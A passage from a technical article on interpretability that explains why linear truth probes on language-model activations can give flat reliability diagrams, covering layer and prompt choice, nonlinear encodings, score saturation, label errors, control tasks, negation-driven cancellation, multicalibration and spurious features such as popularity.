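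Someone who tested arithmetic at layer 12, because a probe for city statements had worked there, would get a nearly flat plot and could wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of whether a sum is right. (Early layers also cause a special problem with negated statements, where the ranking is reversed rather than lost.)

The model can judge F3 statements without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France, so Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three, four and five cities. Nearly all of the drop in AUROC, from about 1.0 to 0.8, came with the third city. This pattern appeared in all four models. Poulis and colleagues concede that the harder statements are also longer, and that they read only the final token. They also didn't measure whether the models could answer the counting questions, so their results don't show whether the problem lies in the probe or in the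 model's arithmetic.

For one pair of tasks, the probe was at fault. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4. With 600 balanced test statements, chance alone gives between 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of cases, so 0.57 is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the probe's reliability diagram would look almost flat. A probe trained on F4 reached 0.82, so the activations did contain a usable signal, but along a direction that the F3 probe mostly didn't use. Training on a harder task didn't always solve the problem, since a probe trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3.

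A flat plot is a reason to repeat the test at every layer, but picking the best layer afterwards inflates the result. With 478 test statements, the best of 32 useless, independent probes would have an AUROC of about 0.55 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it's still better to choose the layer using one set of statements and report the AUROC on another.

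### Token and prompt

The best token to read can depend on what follows the statement. Roger added distracting endings, such as "That's right!", and read GPT-J's last layer at the new final token. Contrast-consistent probes became much less accurate there, but they did better eight layers earlier. He tentatively suggests that the last layers of a model like GPT-J keep mainly what is needed to predict the next word, which may not include whether the previous sentence was true. Ordinary logistic regression still worked at the last layer, so the information was evidently still there, but he couldn't explain why it worked.

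Poulis and colleagues tested how the text around a statement affects truth probes. They gave the model either the statement alone or a prompt that asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:". They then compared the directions of probes from the two versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For simple facts, the directions were nearly at right angles in some layers. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on the version with the question, but only at certain layers. Arithmetic probes lost less accuracy.

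Dropping "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the change in the final token from a full stop to a colon wasn't the cause. A meaningless first sentence, "Green table running bright.", also moved the directions, though less than a request to judge correctness did.

Including the question about correctness in the prompt sometimes improved transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the question, but their average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with it. Transfer to the counting tasks was poor with every prompt.

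*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found a similar dependence in probes for whether a model can tell it is being tested. Noël kept the task text identical and varied only the framing around it, in 36 combinations. Directions built from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For directions built from different framings, it was 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Adding more framings can fix such a difference, but adding more tasks can't. Noël didn't test truth probes, but notes that some are also built by comparing two average activations.

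Before interpreting a flat plot, one should check that the training and test statements had the same text around them, down to the last token. If the surrounding text had to differ, a new probe trained on the test format will show whether only the direction has changed.

### Truth that a straight line can't separate

Even at the right layer and token, truth may depend on a combination of features that no weighted sum can capture. An invented example uses two features of statements about cities. The first is 1 if the sentence places the city in Europe and −1 if it places it in Asia. The second is 1 if the city really is in Europe and −1 if it is in Asia.

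| Statement | Sentence | Fact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Asia | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Europe | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is in Asia | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A statement is false when exactly one of the two features is 1 (exclusive or). The true and false statements both average (0, 0), so a mass-mean probe has no direction. Logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every statement 0.5, as probe B does. The AUROC is 0.5 along every other direction too. Along (1, 1), for example, the true statements get 2 and −2 and the false ones both get 0, which is the U-shape that a correlation would miss. Yet the product of the two features is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so the activations fully determine whether each statement is true.

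A linear probe with thousands of further components could still separate a small training set of this kind by memorising it. The plot for held-out data would then be flat, with spread-out scores.

One can train a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, on the same activations to look for such patterns. If it works on held-out statements where the linear probe fails, the activations contain information about the labels in nonlinear form. But this doesn't show that the model has worked out whether the statements are true. An early activation for "37 + 15 = 52" might contain just the three numbers, and a large enough probe with enough examples could learn to do the addition itself. Similarly, a nonlinear probe on the table above would itself be comparing the sentence with the fact. A later layer of the model may also make that comparison and store the result along a single direction,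 in which case a linear probe there would find it.

If the nonlinear probe also fails, the model may still encode the information in a form that takes more data to learn, or at another token. Poulis and colleagues list nonlinear encoding among the possibilities they can't rule out for their counting and arithmetic tasks.

### Shifted means, saturated scores and wrong labels

Sometimes a probe ranks the statements well, but the plot hides it. Centring uses the average of the training activations, so if a new set of statements has a different average, because it covers another subject or uses a different prompt, every weighted sum shifts by the same amount. Suppose a new prompt adds (5, 0) to the four activations in the toy example, where the weights were (1, 0.4):

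| Statement | Old sum | Old predicted truth | New sum | New predicted truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2.0 | 0.88 | 7.0 | 0.999 |
| Sevastopol is in Ukraine | 1.8 | 0.86 | 6.8 | 0.999 |
| Baghdad is in China | −1.6 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | −2.2 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 0.94 |

With ten bins, all four statements now fall in the bin between 0.9 and 1. The diagram has a single point, at a score of 0.98 and a share of 50% true, so it shows no trend. But the order of the scores hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 1.

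Subtracting the new set's own average fixes this and requires no labels, but it is only safe if the base rates are similar. In a set where 90% of the statements are true, the average lies close to the true statements, so subtracting it removes part of the difference that the probe measures.

Very large weighted sums cause a further problem because computers round the predicted truth. In the usual 32-bit format, it becomes exactly 1 when the sum is above about 17. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many people run language models, this happens slightly above 6, so the sums of 7.0 and 6.8 in the table would tie. If most statements in a test set tie at 1, the AUROC falls towards 0.5 even though the probe ranked them correctly. Computing AUROC from the weighted sums avoids this.

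Wrong labels can make a plot truly flat. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a balanced set is wrong at random, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

A probe's AUROC drops from 0.9 to 0.82 if 10% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary annotation mistakes therefore weaken the relationship between predicted and actual truth but don't remove it. Half of the labels would have to be wrong at random for it to disappear.

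A coding error can easily do that. If a script shuffles the statements but not the labels, the labels are effectively random. Shifting the labels by one row has the same effect if the file is in random order, but if true and false statements alternate, it reverses every label and the plot slopes down. Scrambled training labels are particularly easy to miss, because a probe with 4,096 components will fit them perfectly. Reading twenty statements next to their labels and scores takes a few minutes and catches most such errors.

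### Controls

A more systematic check is to run the same code on a dataset where a probe should succeed. The cities set is a good choice for most recent models because Poulis and colleagues got nearly perfect results on it. If the plot is flat there too, the fault is almost certainly in the code, the layer or the token. If the probe works there, the next step is to train a new one on the statements that gave the flat plot. If the new probe succeeds, the original had the wrong direction for those statements, as with F3 and F4.

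Another check is to retrain the probe with the training labels randomly shuffled among the statements, test it on held-out statements with their real labels, and repeat this several times. Unlike the permutation test, which keeps the scores fixed, this check repeats the whole fitting procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty. If the real probe's AUROC lies within the range of the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it learned anything that generalizes to new statements. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) made a similar comparison, testing probes for geographical knowledge against a shuffled version averaged over ten repeats.

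In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a harder comparison, using random labels that a probe can memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

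| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its small advantage is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparisons between layers have the same weakness. The first layer gives higher accuracy, but perhaps only because individual words are easier to recognise there. On a harder task, identifying which word in a sentence depends on which, nonlinear probes still did better after Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, so some of that information probably isn't encoded linearly.

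A version for truth probes would give every sentence about a city the same randomly drawn label, whichever country the sentence names. One sentence per city is used for training and the other for testing. If a probe does well on this task but its truth plot is flat, the code works and the activations are readable, but the probe is detecting which city a sentence is about rather than whether it is true. If it fails on both, a technical fault or a lack of data is more likely.

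The control has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. For its controls, the paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

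*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity. It tested a method that identifies parts of speech using a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method got 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that the model being probed can help learn random labels, so a high control score doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline, and treats a low value as a sign that one can't tell what the probe used. That reading is safer than taking a low value as proof that the model lacks the information.

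Roger tested contrast-consistent probes with their random starting weights, before any training, and found an average accuracy of about 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because Burns and colleagues' method allows one to reverse all predictions if accuracy is below 50%. But with a few hundred statements, reversing pure guesses would raise the average only to about 52%. Most of the gain over 50% must come from true and false answers differing along many directions in the activations. Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%, so accuracy would probably be lower on harder ones.

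On such a dataset, a trained probe with 70% accuracy is no better than an arbitrary direction. One with a flat plot is worse, which strongly suggests a fault in the probe. Roger also trained 20 probes in a row, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and their accuracy fell only slightly. When he removed the direction between the average true and average false activations, accuracy dropped to about 50%. A quick way to look for a linear signal that the original probe missed is therefore to compute that direction on the statements behind the flat plot and test it on others of the same kind.

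## Can two real relationships cancel into a flat plot?

A probe's scores can be closely related to truth on each of two kinds of statement and still give a flat plot when a test set mixes them. This happens if true statements score higher than false ones for one kind and lower for the other. The best-documented case is polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative ("Paris is in France") or negated ("Paris is not in France").

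Suppose a test set has 500 statements of each polarity, and the probe gives half of each group 0.1 and the other half 0.9:

| Statements | True at 0.1 | True at 0.9 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 affirmative | 10% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 500 negated | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

The affirmative half is a smaller version of probe A, the negated half is a smaller version of the reversed probe E, and pooling them gives the useless probe C. The Brier scores match this, since A's 0.09 and E's 0.73 average to C's 0.41. Scores and labels are independent in the pooled set, so no permutation test on scores and labels alone can find the relationship within each half. Adding more statements only strengthens the evidence that the pooled plot is flat.

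The two relationships cancel exactly only if they are equally strong and the two groups of statements are the same size. With 800 affirmative and 200 negated statements, 74% of the statements scored 0.9 would be true and 26% of those scored 0.1, which is a clear slope. With 520 and 480, the shares would be about 52% and 48%, a difference that is hard to tell from chance with 500 statements at each score. A near-even mix is common because researchers often build a negated dataset by inserting "not" into every sentence of an affirmative one.

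### Reversals in real models

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes were right less than half the time in five of six combinations of dataset and layer. The same method got 81% to 83% on affirmative scientific facts and 72% to 77% on affirmative company statements. On an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements, accuracy would have been between 59% and 64%. The two relationships therefore cancelled only partly, and a pooled plot would probably have shown a weak upward slope.

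In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (4 to 10), the city probes of Poulis and colleagues were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions. Nearly every false negated statement scored above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

If the AUROC is 1 in one half of a test set and 0 in the other, the pooled AUROC can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, because it also depends on pairs with one statement from each half, such as a true affirmative statement and a false negated one.

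### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with a simple model of the activations:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. (In this section, $p$ means polarity and $s$ means predicted truth.) The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without any "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so $\tau$ and $p$ are both −1 and $\tau p$ is 1, as it is for "Paris is in France".

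They estimated both directions by least squares from six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated dataset, and tested them on topics they had left out. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities, while the AUROC of $t_P$ was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pattern in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 families.

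A probe with weights $w$ reduces the activation to a weighted sum. Writing $g = w \cdot t_G$ and $q = w \cdot t_P$ gives

$$w \cdot a \approx w \cdot \mu + \tau\,(g + p\,q)$$

On average, true affirmative statements score $2(g+q)$ above false ones, and true negated statements score $2(g-q)$ above false ones. If the probe works on affirmative statements, $g+q$ is positive. But if $q$ is larger than $g$, false negated statements score higher on average than true ones. If $g$ and $q$ are equal, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

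If a share $f$ of the test set is affirmative and both halves have the same base rate and the same $\mu$, the pooled gap is

$$2\big[g + (2f-1)\,q\big]$$

With equal halves this is $2g$, so the pooled gap is zero only if $g = 0$, meaning the probe's direction is at right angles to $t_G$. If the scores also have the same random spread in both halves, the whole reliability diagram is flat.

This toy example sets $\mu$ to zero, $t_G$ to (1, 0) and $t_P$ to (0, 2):

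| Statement | Label | Activation | Sum, weights (0, 1) | Sum, weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | 0 | (−1, −2) | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | (1, −2) | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | (−1, 2) | 2 | 3 |

With weights (0, 1), one of the two statements at each score is true, so the plot is flat and the AUROC is 0.5. On the same activations, weights (1, 0) would perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones.

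A mass-mean probe trained only on the affirmative statements would learn the weights (1, 2), up to overall scale. These weights give a pooled AUROC of 0.75, so the pooled scores carry some information about truth. But sums of 5 and 3 become predicted truths of 0.99 and 0.95, which fall in the same bin of a ten-bin diagram, and the two negative sums also share a bin. The diagram therefore has only two points, both at 50% true, and looks flat.

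### How the balance changes with depth

For a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements, $w$ is proportional to $t_G + t_P$. The difference $g - q$ is then proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

so the negated half reverses exactly when $t_P$ is the longer of the two vectors.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations $t_G$ and $t_P$ each explain at every layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in LLaMA3-8B, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. If the two directions are close to perpendicular, these shares are roughly proportional to their squared lengths, so $t_P$ is about 1.9 times as long as $t_G$ at layer 7.

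The formula then predicts a reversal at layer 7, no separation of negated statements at layer 12 and correct ranking at layer 16. This fits the probes' results well, even though Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression instead of mass-mean probes. They conclude that the two-direction structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. If a plot from an early layer is flat or falling, the obvious next step is to train and test the probe again on a middle layer.

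The same formula explains an older puzzle. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-13B, the truth directions of affirmative and negated city statements were roughly at right angles, while those of "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements were nearly opposite. If true and false statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ in one group and along $t_G - t_P$ in the other, the two directions are perpendicular when $t_G$ and $t_P$ have equal lengths and nearly opposite when $t_P$ is much longer.

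The number comparisons show that a reversal can occur without the word "not". Whether one occurs also depends on the model, since Bürger and colleagues found that both kinds of comparison separated only along $t_G$ in LLaMA3-8B.

### Training on both polarities

Over a balanced set of both polarities, the $t_P$ terms cancel, so the average true activation minus the average false one is $2t_G$. The cancellation is useful here because it isolates $t_G$. In tests by Bürger and colleagues, logistic regression trained on both polarities reached an average accuracy of 94.6% on new topics.

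Adding negated statements to the training data can't help a linear probe at a layer where $t_G$ is close to zero. The activations would contain the polarity and the product $\tau p$ but not $\tau$ itself, and recovering $\tau$ means multiplying the two. This is the exclusive-or problem again, which no weighted sum can solve. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and some negated company statements to their training data, accuracy on negated facts was still only 53% to 60%.

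Bürger and colleagues also centred each dataset separately, so subtracting $\mu$ removed any general difference between affirmative and negated sentences. Subtracting a single average for the whole test set leaves that difference in the scores. In the toy example with weights (0, 1), suppose affirmative statements score 3 higher and negated ones 3 lower. The sums, from lowest to highest, are now −5 (true), −1 (false), 1 (false) and 5 (true). The AUROC is still 0.5, but the plot is U-shaped instead of flat, so a test on resolution could detect it.

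Offsets of this kind are common. When Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on city statements, all roughly 200 errors were false statements classified as true. The AUROC along $t_G$ was 1, but the cut-off learned from other topics was in the wrong place.

### Plotting each subgroup

The remedy for cancellation is a separate plot and AUROC for each polarity, topic and sentence template. An AUROC near 0 in a subgroup means the scores are informative but have the wrong sign. At 0.5, reversing the scores will not help, and one should first check for a U-shape or further subgroups that cancel.

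Cox's regression can test for a difference in sign directly if it includes polarity:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(s) + c\,p + d\,p\,\text{logit}(s)$$

The slope is $b+d$ for affirmative statements and $b-d$ for negated ones. In the opening example, $b$ is 0 and $d$ is 1.

Separate plots also help when the pooled plot looks good. Suppose a probe gives every company statement 0.8 and every city statement 0.2, and 80% of the company statements and 20% of the city statements are true. With 500 statements on each topic, the pooled plot is perfectly calibrated and the AUROC is 0.8, but the probe can't tell true from false within either topic. Less extreme problems also occur in probes that rank well overall. Mishra and colleagues list "negation rejection" as one of three recurring patterns among their medical probes' most confident errors.

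A subgroup AUROC of 0.5 doesn't show that the activations lack the information. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, kept the items and labels fixed and negated only the question put to the model, for example by asking whether an answer was incorrect instead of correct. Their probes read the final layer just before the model's answer. These are the AUROCs under the negated question:

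| Task | Original probe | Probe trained on the negated question | Original probe after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Is a response safe? | 0.480 | 0.881 | 0.891 |

The correction needs no labels for these tasks. It subtracts each item's activation under one instruction from its activation under another, finds the few directions that account for most of these differences, and removes those directions from the probe's weights. The two-direction formula suggests why this works. If $p$ is the polarity of the question, the two activations for one item differ by $2\tau t_P$ plus a constant, so removing the main direction of the differences removes $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

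Jang and colleagues negated questions, which changes the answer the model has to give, and found that this caused problems in late layers. When the task was to judge whether an answer was correct, negation barely changed the AUROC halfway through the model (from 0.786 to 0.783), but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.632 at nine tenths of the depth. Poulis and colleagues negated statements, which changes whether they are true, and found problems in early layers. No single layer therefore avoids both.

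Sometimes the model itself handles negated statements badly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which have had no instruction training. All six got at least 88.7% of affirmative prompts right but did much worse on negated ones, even though a measure of their sensitivity to negation was above 95%. For such a model, a weak plot on negated statements may accurately reflect its ability.

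### Calibration within subgroups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a standard that rules out this kind of cancellation. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within every one of them. Leaving aside scores that occur very rarely, this requires

$$\lvert P(y=1 \mid s = v,\ \text{group } S) - v \rvert \le \alpha$$

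for every group $S$ in the collection and every score $v$, where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap. They proposed it as a measure of fairness, to stop errors about one part of a population from disappearing in the average.

Checking that each group's average score matches its share of true statements isn't enough. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) calls this requirement multiaccuracy, and it is weaker than multicalibration. The opening example meets it, because both halves have an average score of 0.5 and are 50% true, but fails multicalibration, because only 10% of the negated statements scored 0.9 are true.

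Recalibrating each half separately repairs the scores. Scores for affirmative statements stay the same, scores for negated statements swap 0.1 and 0.9, and the result is probe A, with an AUROC of 0.9. Recalibrating the pooled set would move every score to 0.5.

That constant 0.5 is also multicalibrated for the two polarities, since each half is 50% true. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a predictor can be calibrated within a group just by giving every member the group's average. The constant would fail if the collection also included the group "affirmative statements the old probe scored 0.9", because 90% of those are true.

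*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied multicalibration to scores for whether a model's response is a hallucination. It formed groups by clustering the prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) started from a fixed set of groups and studied how adding more groups affects the overall error.

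### The danger of searching for subgroups

With enough subgroups, one will show a slope by luck. Suppose a useless probe scores 1,000 statements on 20 topics, with 25 true and 25 false statements per topic. By the formula for chance results, the margin for each topic's AUROC is ±0.16 around 0.5. About two times in three, at least one topic will fall outside that margin. The highest AUROC of the 20 will average about 0.65. Allowing for 20 comparisons widens the margin to about ±0.25.

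Choosing groups after looking at the labels is worse. For any probe, the statements it classified correctly form a subgroup with an AUROC of 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The predictor may have missed something about the group, or its members may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that are large enough and can be identified from the data without knowing the outcomes. Grouping by polarity meets the second condition, since anyone can tell whether a sentence is negated without knowing whether it is true.

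Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbours. They tested this method on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The predictor's log-odds were right in one cluster, 1 too high in another and 1 too low in the third. The predictor looked almost perfectly calibrated in the pooled diagram, but the errors the method estimated had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, calibration errors often varied with the kind of input, though they were mostly uniform for some combinations of model and benchmark.

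Without restrictions, this search can put each training case in its own neighbourhood and fit noise. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalise neighbourhoods below a minimum size and choose the settings on separate data. A simple version of this precaution for a truth probe with a flat plot is to look for subgroups in one half of the test set and report their AUROCs only from the other half.

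## Has the probe learned something other than truth?

A probe can fit its training labels using any feature in the activations that coincides with truth in the training set. True statements are usually more widely believed than false ones, easier to find online and more likely as a string of words. A probe that responds to one of these features gives a good plot even on the held-out part of its own dataset, because the feature coincides with truth there too. The plot goes flat on data where the feature no longer coincides with truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its own probes may have this problem, because language models learn by imitating human text and a probe is therefore likely to capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

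### A feature that stops agreeing with truth

Suppose a probe responds only to whether a statement is widely believed. Half of its training statements are true, and people widely believe 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Logistic regression then gives believed statements a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.05. The results on new data depend on how often belief and truth agree there:

| Test statements | Agreement | True at 0.05 | True at 0.95 | AUROC |
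|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Some obscure facts | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Many misconceptions and surprising truths | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Mostly misconceptions and surprising truths | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.2 |

At 50% agreement, the plot is as flat as probe C's, and the ECE is 0.45.

Real probes usually mix several features. Let $b$ be 1 for believed statements and −1 for the others. Suppose the activations also hold a weak truth feature $t$, which is 1 for 80% of true statements and −1 for 80% of false ones. If the two features make their errors independently, the best weighted sum adds up the log-odds that each one contributes:

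$$z = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,b + \log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\,t \approx 2.94\,b + 1.39\,t$$

The last column below is for a test set in which belief is unrelated to truth:

| $b$ | $t$ | Predicted truth | Share true in training | Share true in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 80% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.83 | 83% | 20% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.17 | 17% | 80% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.01 | 1% | 20% |

This probe is perfectly calibrated in training, with an AUROC of 0.98. On the test set, its AUROC is 0.65 and its diagram zigzags. With two bins, the diagram is flat because half of the statements on each side of 0.5 are true. The probe does use a truth feature, but it gives belief more than twice as much weight because belief predicted the training labels better.

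Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, ran into a real case of a direction that tracks the wrong feature. They wanted to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, and they computed a direction from 50 examples in two ways. One subtracts the activation for the question with a blank answer from the activation for the question with its correct answer. The other subtracts the average activation for the wrong answers instead. They then chose the answer that scored highest along the direction:

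| Model | Correct minus blank | Correct minus wrong | Model's own answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1% | 44.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 61.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.6% | 66.5% | 44.4% |

Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The "correct minus blank" direction mostly encodes that an answer is present, whether right or wrong. But the differences used to compute it were far more consistent across questions, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 to 49, compared with 8 to 10 for the comparison direction. So a clean, stable direction is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

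### From one dataset to many

Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how far a probe's accuracy can drop on new data in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They trained probes for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested them on eight other datasets of trivia, science questions, summaries and story endings. Accuracy fell from 82.3% on TruthfulQA to 54.4% on the other datasets for logistic regression, and from 77.1% to 50.7% for a mass-mean probe. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

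TruthfulQA may be an unusually bad training set for truth probes. Many of its wrong answers are common misconceptions, so a probe could do well on it by learning that popular answers are false, a rule that would fail on ordinary trivia.

Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They kept the same test datasets, which came from three other kinds of task.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
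|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets, none from the test tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also the other datasets from the same test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Also the test dataset's own training part | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each. We would expect this if spurious features were a large part of the problem, because a probe gives little weight to a feature that marks true answers in one dataset but not in the other 40. Still, logistic regression gained another ten points when it was trained on the test dataset itself, so some of what it uses is specific to each dataset.

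*Probing the Geometry of Truth* got good transfer from much narrower training data. Its probes were trained on simple statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical elements. On Llama-3.1-8B, they also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", MMLU exam questions, TriviaQA, and questions about a passage in the prompt. The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient, but the TriviaQA result is clearly better than chance. The model gave 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of all answers were right. The probe scored 80.3% of the answers above 0.5, and 64.1% of those were right. That leaves only about 20% of the lower-scoring answers right, so the plot rises.

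On MMLU, these probes even ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. But the MMLU probes may have overfitted, because they had only about 4,000 training examples for 4,096 components.

A control in the same paper also shows that the words in a sentence were not enough on their own for the probes to work. With randomly initialised weights, the activations still depend on those words, but probes for animal statements reached an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58. With the trained weights, they all reached 1.0. The control can't rule out that the probes use a feature such as popularity, because a model learns that in training too.

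### Plausible falsehoods and unfamiliar wording

Azaria and Mitchell's random substitutions produced false statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could reject many of these just because the text is improbable. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by building false statements about as probable as the true ones.

They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For each true statement, they substituted every other value in the table and computed the perplexity of each version. They kept the statement only if the true version ranked among the most probable 10%. They then drew a false version from those with less than 1.1 times the true version's perplexity. In the finished dataset, the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

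These are the accuracies at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b for probes trained on the original data:

| Topic | Random false statements | Plausible false statements | Size of the plausible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 674 |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 336 |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 326 |
| Elements | 70% | 68% | 118 |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 116 |

Mean accuracy over the five topics falls from 83% to 74%, so improbable wording probably explains part of the earlier accuracy, but not most of it. The exception is animals, where accuracy is 58% on 116 statements, which is within the range expected from guessing.

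The probes did much worse in a second experiment by Servedio and colleagues, who had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. Even though the probes were trained on the same kind of data, their average accuracy was only 55% to 60% for both models at every layer tested.

This may be partly because the selection removes a shortcut. In most datasets of model answers, a probe can score well by recognising easy questions, as suggested by the AUROC of 0.76 that Orgad and colleagues found before the model had answered. When every question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, its difficulty no longer predicts the label. The selection also leaves only questions where the model's knowledge is unreliable, so a weak signal is expected.

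*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* kept the facts and changed the wording. It added typos and stray punctuation, inverted the word order so that sentences sounded like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. It also trained new probes on each altered version, so a direction left over from the original wording can't explain a poor result. On the original Azaria and Mitchell statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. For typos, punctuation and word order, AUROC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it even though perplexity barely changed. (Negation did no harm once the probe was retrained.)

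The paper concludes that the model's knowledge is tied to how the facts are worded in its training data. That may be too strong for some of the changes, since a typo can garble the name that the fact is about. On these statements, the model's own judgments of "true" or "false" also got worse, and faster than the probes did. The model may just have trouble reading heavily altered text. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC fell at a similar rate on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

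### One truth direction or many?

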